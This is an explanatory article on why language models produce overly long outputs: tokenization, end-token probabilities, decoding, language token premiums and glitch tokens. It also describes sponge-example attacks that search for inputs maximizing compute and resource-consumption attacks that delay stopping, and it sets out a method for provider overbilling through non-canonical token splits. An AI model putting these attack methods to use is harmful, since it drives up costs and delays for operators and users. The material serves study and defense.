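# How Tokenization Can Make Language Models Generate Excessively Long Outputs

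## How a model reads text as tokens and decides when to stop

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Tokens are units of text such as words, word fragments, single characters or bytes. A program called the tokenizer converts the user's text into tokens, the model adds new tokens, and the tokenizer converts those back into text. The length of the output is not fixed in advance. Generation ends when the model produces a special end token, often written EOS for "end of sequence", or when the output reaches its cap, the largest number of new tokens that the operator allows.

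Over-generation is output much longer than the task needs. For example, a model may answer a one-sentence question with thousands of tokens. This can be an ordinary fault, or an attacker can provoke it because every token costs money. Explaining either case starts with how text becomes tokens and what makes the end token likely.

### From text to tokens

The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that a model can read and write. A list of whole words would never be complete, because names, compounds and inflected forms keep appearing. Single characters would keep the list short, but every text would then become a long sequence of tokens. Most models use a compromise called byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a method of data compression. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language.

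The method starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighboring symbols in a body of training text, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol, and repeats. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, so the final size is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges.

Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a training text of just four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. A dot marks the end of a word. The method learns four merges, in this order: r with the dot, l with o, lo with w, and e with r·. Applied to "lower", a word that is not among the four, they work as follows:

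- Start: l o w e r · (six symbols)
- After merge 1: l o w e r·
- After merge 2: lo w e r·
- After merge 3: low e r·
- After merge 4: low er· (two symbols)

The new word takes two tokens instead of six. This reduction depends on which pairs were common in the tokenizer's training text. If a string is made of rare pairs, the tokenizer has no merges for it and leaves it split into many short tokens.

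A character may also be missing from the vocabulary. A tokenizer can then represent it by the bytes that computers use to store text. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one to four bytes for each character. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that contains all 256 can represent any text.

Tokenizers use bytes in two ways. Byte-level tokenizers, such as those of GPT-2 and Llama 3, start from the 256 possible bytes and learn to merge them into longer tokens. Others start from characters and use bytes only for characters that lack their own vocabulary entries, which is called byte fallback. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) explains that the designer of such a tokenizer sets a "character coverage", usually about 0.9995. The most common characters, which together make up that share of the training text, get their own entries, and the tokenizer spells the rest in bytes. Google's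 Gemma and the Llama models before Llama 3 work this way.

Both designs share a weakness in that they can split a single character into several tokens. The Devanagari letter n, for example, takes three bytes in UTF-8. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), which concerns tokenizers for Indian scripts, points out that every such letter becomes three tokens if the training text contained too little Devanagari for merges to form. Characters that need four bytes, including most emoji, can become four tokens. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) identifies rare Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters and emoji as the most affected.

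### From tokens to a choice

A neural network computes with numbers, so each vocabulary entry has an input vector, a list of numbers that stands for the token when the model reads it. The network's layers combine the vectors of the text so far into one state vector, s. To write, the model compares s with an output vector u for every entry in the vocabulary. The score of token v is the product of the two vectors:

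z(v) = u(v) · s

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Some models, including the one *CTRL* (2019) introduced, use the same vector for a token in both reading and writing. Training barely adjusts the vectors of a token that hardly occurs in the training data, which is one cause of glitch tokens.

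The end token is a vocabulary entry like any other. It has an output vector, and at every step the model scores it along with all the other tokens and uses those scores to choose the next one.

The decoding method determines which token comes next. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Plain sampling (also called ancestral sampling) draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The temperature, T, divides every score before softmax. A T near zero makes sampling almost greedy, and a high T makes the probabilities more even. Two common variants of sampling draw from only the most probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold.

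Greedy decoding suits questions with one right answer, but it tends to repeat phrases. *CTRL* therefore introduced the repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The original rule divided such a score by a number θ, with θ at about 1.2. That goes wrong for negative scores: dividing −2 by 1.2 gives about −1.67, which makes the repeated token more likely. The form now in use treats the two cases separately:

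z′ = z / θ if z is zero or more

z′ = z × θ if z is below zero

With θ = 1.2, a score of 6 falls to 5 and a score of −2 falls to −2.4. The penalty also raises the relative chance of every token that has not yet appeared, normally including the end token. OpenAI's interfaces offer two simpler penalties, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes. The frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a token's score for each earlier appearance, and the presence penalty subtracts one flat amount if the token has appeared at all.

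The two-case formula also has a flaw. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the position of zero is an arbitrary result of training. The penalty depends on that position, so the same setting in effect applies a different penalty to each model. In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) ran five models twice at θ = 1.3, once with 5 added to every score and once with 5 subtracted. The two outputs would have been identical without a penalty, but 58 to 96% of the tokens differed. Much of that difference is a knock-on effect, since texts that diverge early stay different.

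The penalty also applies equally to loops and to repetition that the format requires, such as the brackets and quotation marks in JSON, a common data format. When Hollows had a coding model fill in 200 JSON templates, 97% of the outputs were valid without the penalty, 95.5% at θ = 1.1, and 23% at θ = 1.3. Applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw scores brought validity back to 97% but suppressed repetition less. According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), recent frontier chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty, even under greedy decoding.

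### The stopping probability

Let h(t) be the stopping probability, which is the chance that token t is the end token, given the prompt and all earlier tokens. Statisticians call this kind of quantity a hazard and use it to analyze the time until death or mechanical failure. *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it to predict output length in models that fill in many positions of a text at once.

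The chance of a long output follows directly. Let L be the position of the end token. For L to exceed n, each of the first n tokens must be something else. The first avoids the end token with probability 1 − h(1). Given that, the second avoids it with probability 1 − h(2), and so on. Multiplying these gives:

P(L > n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

This holds for one fixed text. When the model samples its output, the text is random, so P(L > n) is the average of this product over the texts the model might generate.

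The simplest case is a constant h. The product is then (1 − h) to the power n, and the mean length is 1/h.

| Stopping probability h | Mean length in tokens | Chance of passing 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 128 | about 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 1/6,000 | 6,000 | 43% |
| 1/100,000 | 100,000 | 95% |

If the end token has a 0.8% chance at each step (h = 1/128), it is practically impossible for an output to pass 5,000 tokens. If the chance is 0.02% (h = 1/6,000), this happens almost half the time. A small change in one token's probability, kept up over many steps, is enough to turn a short answer into a stall, meaning a generation that reaches the output cap without an end token.

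In real models, h varies from token to token. It is close to zero in the middle of a word or inside an unclosed JSON bracket, jumps where the text could reasonably finish, and can then fall again. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) gives the example of training data that contains both "I am a boy" and a longer sentence beginning with the same words. The end token is likely right after "boy", but its probability must drop sharply once the sentence continues.

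Some evidence suggests that models carry an estimate of how much they have left to write. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear readout that could estimate the number of tokens remaining from models' internal states. When a model wrote "Wait" and took back a step in its reasoning, the estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, on grade-school math problems, pushing the internal state along the readout's direction made the output longer, and pushing it the other way made it shorter. So the direction affects output length, at least in that model and on that task.

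Measured lengths also vary far more than they would if h were constant. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) analyzed 100 generated responses to each of 1,000 real chat prompts. An exponential distribution, which a constant h produces, fitted the lengths acceptably for only 10.7% of the prompts. A log-t distribution, which allows for many more extreme values, fitted acceptably for 93.1%. On average, the longest 10% of responses contained 35.7% of all the tokens.

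The proposed explanation is that different continuations of the same prompt have different stopping rates, and a few have very low ones. Average length is a poor guide to this kind of fault because those few continuations can account for nearly all the very long outputs. Suppose 99% of responses to a prompt have a stopping rate of h = 1/128 and 1% have h = 1/6,000. Compared with a prompt where every response has h = 1/128, the mean length rises only from 128 to about 187 tokens, but the chance of passing 5,000 tokens rises from almost zero to 0.4%, and practically all of that comes from the rare 1%.

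### Whether an output can run forever

A model may never stop, even if the end token always has some chance of being chosen. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) call a model "tight" if it stops with probability 1, and they construct a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, that is not tight. Its probability of stopping at step t is 1/(eᵗ + 1), counting t from 0. This is always above zero, but it shrinks so fast that the model has only about a 0.702 probability of ever stopping, so about 30% of its outputs never end.

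A model is tight exactly when its stopping probabilities, averaged at each step over the texts that have not yet ended, add up to infinity. The only exception is the trivial case in which the end token is certain at some step. If the stopping probability at step t is 1/(t + 1), counting from t = 1, this sum is infinite, so the model always stops. But the chance of the output passing n tokens is 1/(n + 1), which falls so slowly that the mean length is infinite.

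Du and colleagues also proved that every Transformer with a fixed number of layers, the architecture behind today's large language models, is tight. Because the vocabulary is finite and the number of layers doesn't change, the state vector stays within bounds however long the text gets, so the end token's probability never drops below some positive minimum. That minimum can be very small. If h stayed at one in a million, an output would have about a 90% chance of exceeding 100,000 tokens.

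The proof also covers only plain sampling. Greedy decoding, top-k and nucleus sampling all discard low-ranked tokens, and the end token may be among them. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that a model that always stops under plain sampling can run forever under any of these methods. Under greedy decoding, the effective stopping probability at each step is either 0 or 1. In the constant-h example, if the end token has a chance of 1/128 at every step and some other token is always more likely, plain sampling gives 128 tokens on average, while greedy decoding never stops.

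Welleck and colleagues also observed this in practice when they fine-tuned GPT-2 117M, a small early Transformer, on Wikipedia text and had it continue passages using greedy decoding. In 37.91% of cases, it had not stopped after 500 tokens. In a separate test of recurrent networks with a 1,500-token limit, greedy decoding left about 12% of outputs from one type of network unfinished, and plain sampling left none. These rates do not apply to current chat models, because the tested models were old, small and completing encyclopedia text, but the mechanism does not depend on model size.

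One fix is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. Another is to make h rise steadily toward 1. The second fix removed every unfinished output from GPT-2 but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 20.92 to 27.25. Choi and colleagues attribute the increase to h's steady rise, which cannot represent a sentence that could have ended but continued. Their version sets only a rising minimum for h and lets it vary above that.

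### Three routes to a long output

An output can be long in tokens even when the stopping mechanism works properly, because the same text can take more tokens. If a script takes three tokens per character instead of one, and the chance of ending after each character stays the same, then h, the chance of stopping at each token, falls to about a third of its previous value and the mean length in tokens triples. The mean length in characters doesn't change, so a reader who sees only the text won't notice the difference.

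The end token can also come late. In this case, h stays low even though the model has finished the task or never really started it, and the output typically stalls. The model may be stuck in a loop, the decoding method may exclude the end token, or the software may be checking for the wrong one, which often depends on the chat template, the format that marks whose turn it is. An attacker may also have searched for a prompt that keeps h low.

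The remaining possibility is that the task requires a long output. A request for a full novel chapter appropriately keeps h low until the chapter is done, and then the model stops normally. An attacker can exploit this just as well, without using unusual characters or knowing anything about the tokenizer.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks, makes a similar distinction. It separates "overthinking", in which excess output stays on the task and stops normally, from "unbounded drift", in which the output loops or fails to reach an ending. It has no separate category for text that simply takes more tokens. Separating these cases matters because they need different remedies. For example, a loop detector doesn't help with a script that needs more tokens, and a request for a novel can't be fixed by improving the tokenizer.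 The causes can also combine, as when a model repeats rare characters in a loop.

Each new token requires another pass through the network, so longer outputs take longer to produce. Customers who use a model through an API also generally pay by the token. If the chance of stopping at each token, h, drops from 1/128 to 1/6,000 and outputs are capped at 5,000 tokens, the mean length rises from 128 tokens to about 3,400, or roughly 26 times as many.

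Long outputs can also delay other users. A server handles many requests together, and each one occupies memory until it ends. Modern servers let short requests leave as soon as they finish, but a long one can still hold up those waiting in the queue. In the scheduling experiments, which involved no attack, running the requests at risk of running long later cut the delay per token by a factor of 2.31 compared with the best existing method. Zhang and colleagues point to the launch of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in January 2025, when heavy traffic and reasoning that needed more computation than expected together used up the available computing capacity and disrupted the service.

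## Text that takes unusually many tokens

Token inflation is an unusually high number of tokens for a given amount of visible text. Emoji, invisible characters, stacked accents, misspelled words and entire writing systems can cause it.

### Counting from bytes

Unicode, the standard for encoding the world's writing, gives each character a number called a code point. One symbol on the screen may consist of several code points. The emoji of a man, woman, girl and boy standing together has seven, as the blog post *The Truth About the Family Emoji* explains. Four are ordinary emoji, and the other three are zero-width joiners, invisible characters that make software draw their neighbors as a single picture. In UTF-8, each of the four emoji takes four bytes and each joiner takes three:

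4 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 25 bytes

A tokenizer with no merges for the bytes of a 25-byte emoji would use 25 tokens to encode it. Most real tokenizers have some of these merges, so they use fewer tokens, but they still split most emoji. *When Smiley Turns Hostile* (2025) ran 1,393 single-character emoji through the tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and both split more than 97% of them into several tokens.

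*Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) reports token counts for the skin tone modifiers, four-byte code points that change the color of the emoji before them. Llama 3.2 uses three tokens for each modifier. Mistral 7B v0.3 generally uses two, but it uses five for the dark skin tone. Mistral's tokenizer probably puts a space marker in front of the text, so a modifier with its own vocabulary entry takes two tokens, and one split into its four bytes takes five.

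These rates allow an estimate for the family emoji, assuming that its members split as the skin tones do and that no token spans two characters:

| Tokenizer | Tokens per emoji | Tokens per joiner | Whole family emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for every code point | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 (estimate) | 3 | 1 to 3 | 15 to 21 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (estimate, with space marker) | 1 or 4 | 1 or 3 | 8 to 26 |
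| Bytes only | 4 | 3 | 25 |

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested invisible characters on ten tokenizers and found that each one usually adds no more than one token, often less than an emoji adds. But invisible characters also break up the text around them. A common five-letter word is normally one token. With an invisible character between every two letters, the tokenizer can no longer merge the letters, so the word can become nine tokens, five for the letters and four for the invisible characters.

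Combining marks, which attach to the preceding letter, have a similar effect. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) gives the example of a word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar. The word has one consonant and three marks. Each of these four code points takes three bytes, so a model that reads plain bytes needs 12 tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer merges a few of the bytes and needs nine tokens, compared with one for the English "you".

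A character can be common in a language and still rare in the tokenizer's training text. Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-2 has a single token for the Japanese name of the god Zeus but needs three for the much more common character meaning "to say". A typing error can also increase the number of tokens in an English word. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "athazagoraphobia", a 16-letter word for the fear of being forgotten. It takes four tokens with a common English vocabulary, but replacing one letter raises the count to seven.

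### Reading inflated text and writing it

Inflated text in a prompt gives the model more tokens to process, but the model generates more tokens only if the answer has to contain such text. The difference matters because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generates its output one token at a time, and prices reflect this. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, according to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026).

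Suppose a user submits a passage of 1,000 characters. At a typical four characters per token, this is 250 tokens. Now the user puts an invisible character between every two visible ones. If each visible and each invisible character takes one token, the passage grows to about 2,000 tokens and looks the same as before. At the GPT-5 prices, the cost then depends on the request:

| Request | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost in cents |
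|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the clean passage in a sentence | 250 | 30 | 0.06 |
| Summarize the inflated passage in a sentence | 2,000 | 30 | 0.28 |
| Copy the inflated passage; the model drops the invisible characters | 2,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Copy the inflated passage; the model keeps them | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.25 |

The two copies look identical on screen, but one has eight times as many output tokens as the other. The longer one uses up the output cap faster, even though the model hasn't failed to stop. With a cap of 5,000 tokens, the server would cut off any such copy after about 2,500 visible characters, and a log would record a stall. One of the nine ways of provoking long outputs in *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) is "tokenizer stress", which uses prompts containing emoji sequences, combining marks and similar text.

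### Sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues were the first to turn inefficient tokenization into an attack. They define a sponge example as an input designed to maximize a model's energy use or running time without making the input any larger. For text, they measure size in characters, so an attacker can raise the number of tokens the model reads, writes, or both without adding characters.

The search used a genetic algorithm. It began with 1,000 random texts, measured or estimated the computing resources the model used on each, and kept the 10% that used the most. It then joined the left part of one remaining text to the right part of another, changed some words at random, and repeated the process for up to 1,000 rounds. The white-box version estimated resource use from the model's internals, while the black-box version needed only the response time or energy consumption.

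The researchers tried the white-box version on three language-understanding tasks, using the model RoBERTa, and on four translation models. The figures below are multiples of the energy that a graphics processor used on natural text of the same length:

| Task | Characters in input | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
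| Finding what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5 | 26.6 |
| English to French (2014 task) | 15 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| English to German (2016 task) | 15 | 1.6 | 27.8 |
| English to German (2018 task) | 15 | 1.4 | 30.8 |
| English to Russian (2019 task) | 15 | 2.8 | 26.4 |

Random text requires no search, and it takes more computation than natural text on every task because it splits into more tokens. The search added little to this on the first two tasks because the model only chose a label, so the attack had no output to lengthen. On three of the four translation models, which do generate text, the search raised the computation from under 3 times that of natural text to between 26 and 31 times. Most of that increase probably came from longer outputs. The pronoun task also showed a large increase, even though the model wrote no text, but random text accounted for a good part of it.

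Token inflation in the prompt also cannot by itself explain the results of the attack on a commercial service. The researchers ran the black-box search against Microsoft's Azure translator with 50-character inputs, sending about 200,000 queries in total. The response time rose from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. Some translations ran to thousands of characters, so the visible text was itself far too long. A byte-level tokenizer never produces more than one token per byte, so 50 characters can become at most 200 tokens, roughly 16 times the number for ordinary English.

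Sponge examples were also much less effective on models they were not made for. Examples that multiplied energy use by 41 on the 2016 German model multiplied it by only 1.8 to 2.8 on the other three translation models. Shumailov and colleagues reported the problem to Microsoft and proposed that operators measure how much energy normal inputs use and cut off any request that uses far more.

Later work mostly does not target the tokenizer. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes sponge poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts some of the training data so that the model uses more energy, and SkipSponge, which directly alters the weights of a trained model. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, also covers attacks on object detectors and on networks that adjust their computation to each input. The attacks on chat models that Feiglin and colleagues review mainly delay the end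 token or prolong the model's reasoning. This makes sense for an attacker because the number of bytes in a prompt limits how many tokens it can become, while only the output cap limits how long a model can write.

### The same sentence in different languages

Millions of people use extra tokens without any attack, simply by writing in their own language. Petrov and colleagues measured this with FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences that human translators translated into about 200 languages. They define a language's premium as the number of tokens in its version of the text divided by the number in the English version. On the tokenizer of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the premium was 1.6 for Italian, 2.6 for Bulgarian, 3.0 for Arabic and 15 for Shan. Even Portuguese, the language closest to English on this measure, took about 50% more tokens.

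In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied how differences in token counts between languages affected customers of OpenAI's API. Telugu and Georgian needed up to five times as many tokens as Latin-script languages. In tests on news summarization, the total cost in Telugu and Amharic was up to four times that in English. ChatGPT could then handle only 4,096 tokens at once, so most of the summarization tests in these two languages left no room in the prompt for even one worked example. Such examples improved results in many languages, so these users were likely paying more for a worse service.

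A tokenizer encodes a language much more efficiently when more of its training text is in that language. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) trained a series of tokenizers on the same total amount of English and French text, varying only the French share. Raising that share from zero to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it further improved French only slightly and made English less efficient.

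But equal data does not make all languages equal. Ahia and colleagues trained tokenizers on the same content in languages with different scripts, with vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 entries, and the gaps remained. Scripts differ in how many bytes and marks they need, and some languages simply take more characters to express the same content. Serval's French news text has 1.18 times as many characters as the English. On o200k, the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, each French character also takes 1.15 times as many tokens, which gives the total premium:

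1.18 × 1.15 ≈ 1.36

Newer tokenizers have much larger vocabularies, and the premium for major languages has fallen substantially. According to Arimbur and colleagues, the Hindi premium fell from 4.78 on GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.57 on o200k. The premium for Odia, another Indian language, fell from 12.5 to 5.0, but the premium for Santali, written in its own Ol Chiki script, rose from 12.8 to 13.7. A tokenizer from the Indian company Sarvam AI lowers the Santali premium to 1.81, which shows that Ol Chiki text can be encoded efficiently when the vocabulary covers the script.

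Serval compared tokenizers of models in wide use in 2026, using professional translations of English news:

| Tokenizer | French | Simplified Chinese | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o200k | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
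| Mistral Tekken | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 14.32 |

Relative to English, the same Khmer article thus takes nearly six times as many tokens on Mistral's tokenizer as on Gemma's. Writing a language in Latin letters used to avoid much of this increase. On GPT-4's tokenizer, Arimbur and colleagues found that romanized text in South Asian languages took only 25 to 53% as many tokens as the same text in its native script. On o200k, the two versions take about the same number of tokens for most of these languages.

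A premium compares languages on one tokenizer, so it can hide differences between tokenizers. The Claude generation-5 tokenizer has a moderate French premium of 1.45, but Serval counted about 84,000 tokens for the English news text with it, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 with the other tokenizers. A Claude output can therefore appear more than 50% longer in tokens than an identical text from another model. Comparisons of verbosity or per-token prices need to account for this difference.

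Output caps also allow less content in languages that need more tokens. With the o200k tokenizer, a 5,000-token answer in Santali contains about as much as 364 tokens of English. What looks like a stall at a 5,000-token cap may therefore just be a short Santali answer that the server cut off.

### One string, several valid splits

The same text can take different numbers of tokens even with the same tokenizer. The merges always turn a given text into the same sequence, called the canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary usually contains other pieces that spell the same text, and a model can generate any of these alternatives. "Damascus" might be two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus"), four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") or eight single letters. A string of n characters has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible splits, or 128 for "Damascus".

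This makes dishonest billing possible, because the customer sees the text but only the provider sees which tokens the model generated. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could report "Damascus" as four tokens when the model generated two, and the customer could not prove otherwise.

One remedy would be to make providers publish the probability of every token. Many services use nucleus sampling, so a reported split must be false if it contains a token that this method would have discarded. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that passes this check is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. But a provider can cheat without finding the longest one. In the method they devised, the provider splits a few tokens into pieces that nucleus sampling is likely to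 keep, checks the result with a single run of the model, and reports the true split if the check fails.

They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 600 real chat prompts at a temperature of 1.3. How much it could overcharge depended on the nucleus threshold:

- 11.2% at a threshold of 0.99
- 1.8% at 0.95
- 0.28% at 0.90

The method gives a provider a worthwhile gain at temperatures above 1, which suit creative writing, but the gain is small at the stricter thresholds. The experiment concerns what a provider could do, and there is no evidence that any provider does it. A provider that doesn't publish probabilities could go much further and bill every character as a separate token.

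Charging by the character would remove the incentive, because the bill would then depend only on the text. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that if the price of an output is the sum of the prices of its tokens, only a price based on its characters removes the incentive. The provider would then bear the extra cost of text that takes more tokens, so its profit margin would vary between outputs. Customers would still pay different amounts for the same content in different languages, since languages differ in how many characters they need.

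Unusual splits raise a separate question about quality, since models see almost nothing but canonical tokenizations in training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three instruction-tuned models the same questions in three forms: with the canonical split, with a random finer split, and with every character as its own token. Across 20 benchmarks, the models kept this much of their normal performance:

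| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Finer splits generally did more harm, but a few tasks benefited from a different split. Llama's tokenizer normally groups digits from the left. When Llama instead received long numbers in groups of three digits counted from the right, as people write them, its accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

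The models also kept writing in canonical tokens however the prompt was split. So a fragmented prompt does not by itself make an instruction-tuned model write fragmented text, which supports considering input tokens separately from output tokens.

By contrast, base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, wrote misspelled and repetitive text when given a question split into single characters. Zheng and colleagues propose that both kinds of model understand the prompt but take it to be full of spelling mistakes. A base model continues in the same style, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to treat its answer as a separate turn. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes practical use of instruction-tuned models' tolerance for other splits by replacing a badly learned token with several ordinary ones that spell the same text.

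## Glitch tokens and other badly learned vocabulary entries

Rare text often splits into many tokens because the vocabulary has no entry for it. The opposite problem is an entry that the model has barely learned. Researchers use the term "glitch token" for an entry that a model fails to handle correctly. The usual sign is that the model cannot repeat it. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files", and it answered "hello world".

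Glitch tokens became widely known in 2023 through a blog post by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins. They named the post after the most famous case, SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username that had its own entry in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* that OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 still answered "Distribute" when they asked it to repeat the name. Tang and colleagues cite user reports suggesting that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

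### How a string enters the vocabulary but not the training data

Developers usually train the tokenizer separately from the model, on a smaller body of text. Strings that are frequent in that text become tokens, so a name that appears thousands of times on one website can get its own token. If the model's training data contains little from that website, the token rarely appears during the model's training.

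A single file in the tokenizer's training data is sometimes enough to create glitch tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) examined StarCoder2, a family of coding models whose tokenizer training data is public. They traced several long glitch tokens to one document that repeated a string of placeholder Latin, and several Swiss German ones to one file of word-game solutions.

Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, because it keeps an entry for every merge. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitromeFan", another username, and "TheNitrome", an intermediate merge used to build it. Whenever the full name occurs in a text, the tokenizer uses the longer entry, so the fragment almost never appears by itself.

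The match between the two bodies of text makes a large difference, as models that share a tokenizer show. Land and Bartolo tested the roughly 1,000 most suspicious entries in each of these models:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 |

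The developers of GPT-NeoX trained its tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, and the model has very few glitch tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has many. SolidGoldMagikarp fits this pattern. The test confirmed it as a glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself.

Manual additions to the vocabulary and preprocessing of the training text also cause badly learned entries. Cohere's Command R models have more than 1,400 manually added emoji entries that their tokenizer never produces, so it encodes those emoji some other way. In GPT-2, the entries for the tab and carriage return characters appear untrained, which suggests that its training text went through a cleaning step that users' text does not.

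According to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), developers seldom look for such tokens, and artifacts in a vocabulary stay fixed through training and deployment. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) uses the rare entries in a vocabulary to infer whether the tokenizer was trained on a particular dataset. Removing those entries weakens the evidence, but the way the tokenizer then fragments the text can still reveal whether the dataset was used.

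### What happens to the vectors

Training affects a token's input vector and its output vector, u, in different ways. Let s be the model's state vector, p(v) the probability it gives token v, and η the step size. In the simplest form of training, the output vectors change after each prediction as follows:

- for the correct next token, u(v) changes by +η × (1 − p(v)) × s
- for every other token, u(v) changes by −η × p(v) × s

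A token that never occurs in the training data is never the correct next token, so training only moves its output vector away from the states that the model typically reaches. The output vectors of all such tokens move in about the same direction, and the model learns to give these tokens very low scores in any context.

Training text changes a token's input vector only when it contains that token. The only other influence is weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks weights slightly at every step. If a vector loses 0.003% of its length per step, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, the vector stays near its random starting value. In both cases it contains almost no information about the string it stands for, so the model cannot recognize the token in a prompt or easily write it in an answer.

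### Finding glitch tokens

These changes make it possible to look for glitch tokens in the weights before running the model. In models with separate input and output vectors, Land and Bartolo rank the entries by the length of the input vector and treat the shortest as the most suspicious. In models that use one vector for both purposes, they average the vectors of entries known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and call the result r. They then measure how far each entry's direction is from that average:

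C(v) = 1 − (u(v) · r) / (|u(v)| × |r|)

A value near zero means that the entry's vector points in nearly the same direction as those of unused entries. The model is then prompted to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of entries, and an entry is confirmed as a glitch token if the probability the model assigns to it stays below 1% in every prompt.

The statistics tracked how often each token occurred in OLMo's public training data, from the rarest tokens to the most common. Running the prompt test on OLMo's whole vocabulary confirmed 191 glitch tokens, and testing only the 2% of tokens ranked highest by the statistics confirmed about 92% as many. Across the models in the study, confirmed glitch tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary.

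This requires access to the weights. For closed models, Land and Bartolo picked candidates from published tokenizers and tested them through prompts. They confirmed some in Claude 2.1, but none of these worked on the Claude 3 models, which apparently use a different tokenizer.

Li and colleagues count a token as a glitch token if the model fails any of three tasks: repeating it, spelling it with hyphens, or counting its characters. Among 182,517 entries from three tokenizers, they found 7,895 glitch tokens in seven models. Testing a whole vocabulary this way takes hours, so they built a faster tool, GlitchHunter. Because the vectors for glitch tokens lie close together, GlitchHunter groups all the vectors into clusters, tests a sample from each, discards clusters where it finds no glitch tokens, and repeats. This took 80% less time than a full test but found only 63% of the glitch tokens.

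GlitchMiner, the method of Wu and colleagues, looks for tokens that leave the model uncertain. It asks the model to repeat a token t, writes the start of the answer itself ("Sure, the string is:"), and computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

H(t) = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

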